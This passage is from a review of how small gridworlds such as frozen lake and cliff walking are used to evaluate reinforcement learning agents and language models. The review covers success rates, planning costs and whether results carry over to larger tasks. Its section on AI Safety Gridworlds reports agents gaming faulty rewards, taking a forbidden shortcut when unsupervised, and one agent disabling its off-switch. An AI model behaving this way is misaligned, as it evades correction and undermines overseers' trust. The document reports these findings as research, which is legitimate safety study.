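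*RAGEN-2* tests whether a model's written reasoning depends on the map, which a success rate does not show. The test takes a piece of reasoning and calculates which prompt in a batch makes it most likely. If the reasoning depends on the map, that should usually be the prompt the model was given. During training, the test often became less accurate while the reasoning stayed varied, which means that the models were producing different wordings of the same generic text. The test's accuracy often fell before the success rate did.

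### What happens as maps grow

Xu and colleagues tested language models on maps from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, without slipping. They counted only shortest routes as correct, so a safe route with unnecessary moves failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 98.0 per cent on 3 × 3 maps and 38.8 per cent on 6 × 6 maps, though some of its failures may have been safe routes that were longer than necessary.

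They also trained three models on 1,000 maps of each size. One was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers in words. Training raised its overall score from 1.2 to 68.6 per cent. The other two draw a picture of the board after each move and never use words. A program works out the moves from the pictures. One of these models learned by imitating shortest routes. The other trained first on random moves and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting closer to the goal and a penalty for invalid moves.

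| Model after training | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 6 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in words | 97.6% | 86.0% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Draws pictures, trained by imitation | 92.0% | 82.8% | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| Draws pictures, trained by reinforcement | 97.6% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 82.4% |

The last model did much better on larger maps, but only up to 6 × 6, the largest size it had trained on. On 7 × 7 maps, its score dropped by 62 points to 20.4 per cent. A general method for finding routes should not lose that much when the map grows by one row and one column, so the model had evidently learned something tied to the sizes it had trained on.

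The routes were also short. The training set contains 12,806 moves for 4,000 maps, or about 3.2 moves per route, compared with six on the default 4 × 4 lake.

Xu and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of the models that answer in words to misreading the picture. When those models described the map first, 25.7 per cent of the coordinate descriptions and 22.3 per cent of the letter descriptions contained errors, and the models using these formats failed on about 26 and 27 per cent of maps respectively. The similar rates fit that explanation but do not prove it, since a model can misread a cell that its route never touches. Pictures are not always harder than text, since the vision-language model in *RAGEN-2* did slightly better with pictures.

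### The newest scores

In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to describe the current state and predict the next one before each move. Its average score over five tasks, including frozen lake, rose from 0.21 to 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5. The tasks also include robot manipulation and redrawing images, so these averages don't show how well either model did on frozen lake alone.

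*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports frozen lake results separately, with picture input and no slipping. The paper's own method raised a model's score from 9 per cent before training to 77 per cent, while training with the *VAGEN* method brought a model of the same size to 54 per cent. The paper's method adds a backward step, in which the model infers which action caused the change in position between the start and end of a move. The model receives extra reward when the action it took is the best explanation for that change.

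This helped only when the model could not look up the action in its history. With a simpler version of the method, the success rate was 75 per cent when the history was hidden and 40 per cent when it was visible. The method is also better suited to ice that isn't slippery. On the default slippery ice, an agent that correctly chose "down" but slipped left would lose reward because "left" explains the change better.

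The same study tested leading commercial models without training them on the task:

| Model | Success rate on frozen lake |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80% |
| o4-mini | 82% |

With 128 test maps, the standard error of a single run is about 3.5 percentage points. The study averaged three runs, but the differences among the top four models are still too small to rank them reliably.

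Liu and colleagues published these results in September 2026, but all five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show how current frontier models perform. Those newer models can probably solve the text version without slipping, especially if they can run code, because a short breadth-first search program finds the best route on a map of any size. However, none of these studies measures this directly. In picture versions, the model must also read the map from an image. On slippery ice, even a perfect player may score far below 100 per cent.

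### Does training carry over?

*RAGEN* trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and then tested it on frozen lake. At best, the model reached the goal in 21.48 per cent of episodes. The paper reports the same figure when it compares its small trained model with GPT-4o, so the model in that comparison seems never to have trained on frozen lake.

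Training on frozen lake itself gave 21.8 per cent, almost the same as training on Sokoban. Either the skill carried over nearly perfectly from Sokoban, or neither kind of training taught the model much about the lake. The model's score before either kind of training would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include it.

The study also trained a model to imitate routes found by breadth-first search. This model solved 74.6 per cent of Sokoban puzzles but only 23 per cent of frozen lake maps. Breadth-first search ignores slipping, so on the lake the model was probably imitating routes that are only good if the agent doesn't slip.

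These experiments test transfer from Sokoban to frozen lake, so they provide no evidence that practice on frozen lake makes a language model better at other tasks.

### Cliff walking and changing grids

*Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (2025) uses a language model to play standard cliff walking, so that a reinforcement learning agent can start from the model's experience. The prompt gives the board's size, the agent's position and the rules, but no map, so the model has to explore unless it can recall the layout from the textbook example.

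The sample prompt also includes a record of past rewards, which lists the −100 penalty at the start cell, where the agent lands after a fall, rather than at the cliff cell it stepped into. The record alone would therefore not show the model which cell to avoid.

None of these studies tests a language model on a frozen lake, cliff or bridge whose rules change during an episode. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests a related skill with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 5 Sonnet. The prompt states the rules, shows a grid of about 250 cells and lists every event, up to 64 in total, and the model has to predict the result. The model therefore has no hidden change to detect and no route to choose.

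## What small grids can show about larger systems

Luo and colleagues write that frozen lake and cliff walking help gauge how well an algorithm scales to larger problems. Their two boards have 16 and 48 cells. Most of their evidence on scaling is the time their planners took to choose a single move.

### The price of looking ahead

Lecarpentier and Rachelson show that the number of positions at the bottom of the search tree in RATS can reach

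(states × actions)^depth.

The small lake has 16 cells and four actions, so this gives 64³, or about 262,000, for a search three moves deep. A search six moves deep, the length of the shortest route to the goal, gives 64⁶, or about 69 billion.

| Grid | Cells | Limit on positions at depth 3 | RATS, time per move | ADA-MCTS, time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 16 | 262,144 | 23.66 s | 6.66 s |
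| Cliff walking | 48 | 7,077,888 | 20.12 s | 6.33 s |
| Bridge | 15 | 216,000 | 24.65 s | 3.73 s |

The times reported by Luo and colleagues don't follow the formula. The formula's upper limit on the number of positions is 27 times as high for the cliff as for the lake, but RATS was slightly faster on the cliff, and it was slowest on the smallest board. The limit assumes that any action might lead to any cell. When slips only go sideways, an action leads to three cells at most, so each extra move multiplies the tree by no more than 12, whatever the size of the board.

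Depth makes the search slow. If each extra move multiplies the time by 12, the 24 seconds on the lake become about five minutes at depth four, an hour at depth five and 11 hours at depth six. This fits the hours per decision that led Luo and colleagues to stop at three moves.

Much of this computation is avoidable on a small board. RATS derives the worst future for each cell and step from the current snapshot alone, so the result does not depend on how the agent got there. A program could calculate it once and reuse it. A search six moves deep on the lake would then need at most 264 worst-case calculations (11 cells, 4 actions, 6 moves), whereas the tree has up to three million positions at the bottom. The hours of computation therefore reflect how the published algorithm organises its search, and are little guide to worst-case planning in general. A version that reused its results would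 look fast on the lake, but that speed would also be a poor guide to larger problems, where an agent may rarely meet the same state twice.

ADA-MCTS took about a quarter as long as RATS, and its running time depends mainly on its fixed number of simulations. A larger board might need many more simulations for an equally good move. The only way to find out is to run the same task at several sizes, which Luo and colleagues did not do. Their timings support the conclusion that RATS, as published, is already too slow on 16 cells to search as far ahead as the goal. Lecarpentier and Rachelson call RATS computationally intensive and leave larger problems to future work.

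A planner that works on a grid may not apply to even a simple continuous system such as CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of four continuous numbers, which are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. Keplinger and colleagues give no CartPole scores for RATS and ADA-MCTS, which they list as "not applicable". Dividing each number into ten bands would turn CartPole into a grid of 10,000 cells, which is still manageable. But their toolkit also includes a simulated humanoid robot, for which they publish no scores. Its state has 348 numbers, and even two bands for each would give more than 10¹⁰⁴ cells.

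### What a grid leaves out

On all three grids, the agent always knows which cell it is in, though the changing versions hide the slip probability. Suppose instead that an agent on the default lake cannot tell cell 9 from cell 10. The only move that cannot end in a hole is "down" in cell 9 and "left" in cell 10. If the agent is equally likely to be in either cell, even its best choice has a one in six chance of an immediate fall. A low number of falls on these grids therefore does not show that an agent would be careful when it has to infer where it is.

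Agents usually see less of the environment's state in larger benchmarks than in small grids. Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers should treat the Atari video games, a standard test for learning agents, as partially observable. Agents usually receive the last four images instead of one, and changing that number has a large effect on their scores.

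**Function approximation.** Updating one entry in a table does not change the others, but a neural network uses the same weights for every cell, so an update for one cell can change the estimates for all the others. Guarantees that depend on separate entries therefore do not carry over. On the standard cliff, a Q-learning agent whose table starts with optimistic values never repeats a fatal action. With a network, a later update for another cell could raise the estimate for a fatal action enough that the agent takes it again.

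In frozen lake and cliff walking, the designer has specified every hazard in advance. An agent that never falls has avoided only those hazards, which is weaker evidence than it sounds that it will avoid harm where nobody has specified them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a grid that comes closer to testing for unforeseen harm. A box stands between the agent and the goal, and the reward does not depend on what happens to the box. If the agent takes the shorter route, it pushes the box into a corner and can never move it back. But the designers of this grid also anticipated the harm it tests for.

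**Disagreement about the reward.** On the default lake with no time limit, the break-even penalty for a fall is about 4.7, so someone who sets the penalty at 1 and someone who sets it at 10 would want opposite policies. A high return shows that the agent did well under one person's penalty, but not which penalty is right.

Leike and colleagues address a related problem by scoring each agent with both a reward it can see and a hidden "performance function" that measures what the designers wanted. They call a task a robustness problem if the two are identical and a specification problem if they differ. Frozen lake, cliff walking and the bridge are all robustness problems in this sense.

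### Failures in AI Safety Gridworlds

The suite has eight environments, none larger than 10 × 10, with a limit of 100 moves. In several, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal, and by default it loses one point per move. Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, with small neural networks for a million moves each. A2C learns a policy directly, while Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN, the neural-network form of Q-learning. The researchers ran each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results are somewhat flattering.

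| Environment | What the designers wanted | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Laps around a track | Both moved back and forth over one tile, which paid just as well |
| Tomato watering | Watered plants | Both used a bucket that made every plant look watered |
| Absent supervisor | No shortcut, watched or not | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was away |
| Off-switch | No interference with interruptions | A2C disabled the switch, Rainbow did not |
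| Lava world | A safe crossing after the lava moved by one cell | Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5 |
| Island | No contact with water, even while learning | Both learned the route, after entering the water more than 100 times |

Leike and colleagues call such grids minimal safety checks. They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one, but they warn that a test suite can reveal problems without ever proving that there are none. For example, a single failure disproves the claim that an algorithm is safe whenever its surroundings change a little, but a success shows only that it was safe in the case tested.

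A failure in a small grid is relevant to a larger system only if its cause is also present there. The lava agents had trained on a single map. As Leike and colleagues point out, the shifted map would not be unusual for an agent trained on many variants, so their result is evidence against training on one map more than against the algorithms. Both agents also needed considerable tuning before they could maximise even the visible reward, and poor settings could cause a failure that better settings would prevent.

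The boat race result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the size of the board. The agents did what they were trained to do, but the reward was wrong, and a more capable agent would have no reason to stop exploiting it. Leike and colleagues suggest that safety research should prioritize specification problems over robustness problems because an agent gains reward by becoming more robust, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault.

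One environment in the suite gives the same result as cliff walking. The agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards nine in ten of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky when it used its usual Q-learning update, but learned to walk around the flask when the researchers replaced that update with Sarsa's. Only Sarsa took the random moves into account, so the difference between the two update rules held on a different map and with neural networks instead of tables.

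### What small tests do well

Knowing the highest possible score on a small grid can help readers spot an implausible result, such as the 0.97 for RATS on the lake, but the exact maximum is usually too hard to calculate for a complex video game.

Small tests are also quick to repeat. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimate that the original Rainbow experiments took about 34,200 hours on graphics processors (57 Atari games, five runs of each, five days per run). They used four small control tasks instead, including CartPole, and an agent trained on each in under two hours on an ordinary processor. Ten runs of each gave inconclusive results, so they ran 100, which would be impractical for most large tasks.

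This advantage disappears if the agent is slow. NS-Gym can simulate over 3,000 moves a second on the lake, even if the ice changes at every move. But RATS takes 24 seconds per decision, so it needs 39 minutes for an episode of 100 moves and almost three days for 100 such episodes. That may be why Luo and colleagues seem to have run about 20 episodes, judging by their standard errors.

A third advantage is that a small test can isolate a cause. Osband, Doron and colleagues collected the bsuite tests with this aim in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In one test, the agent sees a signal, +1 or −1, and has to repeat it N steps later. A2C with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well up to N = 30 and then dropped sharply to chance. The researchers could trace the drop to their having trained the network on sequences of 30 steps. Running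 all of bsuite on DQN also cost less than $6 in 2019.

Osband and colleagues also require each test to come in many sizes, so that the result is a curve instead of a single score. Their exploration task, deep sea, runs from 10 to 50 levels. Of the three agents they tried, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for efficient exploration, handled the larger sizes. Its learning time rose regularly enough with size that they expected the trend to continue beyond 50 levels.

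Frozen lake in its standard form fails this requirement. Its two fixed maps differ in kind as well as size, since only the larger one has a safe route, and random maps differ in the same uncontrolled way. Cliff walking would be easy to adapt, because a designer can add columns and leave everything else alone:

| Columns | Best return | Attempts along the edge that end in a fall, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
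| 12 | −13 | 24% |
| 24 | −25 | 44% |
| 48 | −49 | 70% |

The detour through the middle row adds two steps at every width, while the penalty for following the edge during exploration grows with the width. Testing a planner or learner on such a series of grids could support the kind of claim about scaling that Luo and colleagues had in mind.

### Do small-task rankings carry over?

Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether the inventors of Rainbow would have reached the same conclusions on small tasks. They tested its components on the four control tasks and on MinAtar, a set of five Atari games reduced to 10 × 10 grids. They confirmed the main conclusion, that the agent with all the components was the best overall. Learning the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average had helped on Atari, but adding this component to DQN made the agent worse on some of the small tasks.

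They also found that DQN learned much better on the small tasks when they replaced its usual measure of error, the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, with the ordinary squared error. They then checked this on 60 Atari games, where the squared error was again better if they trained the network with Adam, a newer optimiser. With the optimiser from the original DQN work, the Huber loss tended to do better.

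Their study does not include the three grids. Results from Keplinger and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the grids and CartPole, where the mass of the pole rises after the first step. MCTS does best on CartPole, keeping the pole up for an average of 601 steps when the mass rises to 1.0, compared with 441 for AlphaZero and 136 for DDQN. AlphaZero does much better than MCTS on the cliff.

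Six entries have scores on every task: MCTS, AlphaZero, DDQN and three versions of PA-MCTS. A rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation between CartPole and each of the nine grid settings with a single unannounced change is negative, ranging from −0.09 to −0.66. With only six entries, a correlation would have to be near 0.9 in size to rule out chance, and the three versions of PA-MCTS are closely related. The agents' settings also changed between tasks. On CartPole, MCTS used a discount factor of 0.5 and AlphaZero used none. These results offer no support for using a ranking on the grids to predict one elsewhere, though they don't prove that the order reverses.

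Large benchmarks have the same weakness. Castro shows that DQN and Rainbow can swap ranks depending on which Atari games the comparison includes. The version problem also affects Atari, where some libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and others, including Gymnasium, let it continue by default. This setting alone can greatly change an agent's score. Castro recommends stating exactly how each benchmark corresponds to an MDP, including the discount used in training and the one used in scoring.

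Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that benchmark scores can support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and found that 91 per cent of those with experiments compared performance, while about 35 per cent included controlled tests of how an algorithm works. To see how many runs a fair comparison needs, they ran eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each pairing of algorithm and task, and drew smaller samples from the results.

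With all tasks weighted equally, the usual confidence intervals became reliable only at around 100 runs per pairing, and they were still 0.15 wide on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Many influential papers used between one and five runs. Each run here includes training from scratch, so 100 episodes played with the same trained network would not meet this standard, because they would capture random variation from the ice but not from training.

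Small grids can make it practical to do the larger number of runs that Jordan and colleagues call for, at least with fast agents. But using a small grid doesn't by itself answer their other objection, that a benchmark shows that an algorithm worked well but not why. To find out why, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time. The ablation of ADA-MCTS did this by separating caution from learning, and it explains more about the algorithm's performance than additional scores would.

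### Larger safety suites

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes AI Safety Gridworlds alongside Safety Gym, a suite built on OpenAI Gym and the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Safety Gym, a simulated robot turns and drives towards a goal on a flat surface while avoiding unsafe areas. The suite records several kinds of cost, so it suits constrained MDPs, which keep costs separate from the reward.

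An agent on the slippery cliff can stay safe by waiting against a wall for a helpful slip, but this tactic has no obvious counterpart for a robot that doesn't move on a small grid. Shielding is also harder for such a robot, because there is no short list of cells from which to calculate the chance of a fall.

Other findings from the grids might well reappear in larger systems. An agent that returns to its previous position after every mistake may learn the route without learning caution, as happened under one of Turchetta and colleagues' teachers. A strict limit on harm may keep a robot close to its starting point, as it keeps an agent in the top row of the lake. Both are predictions, because none of the studies discussed here runs the same agents on the three grids and on Safety Gym.
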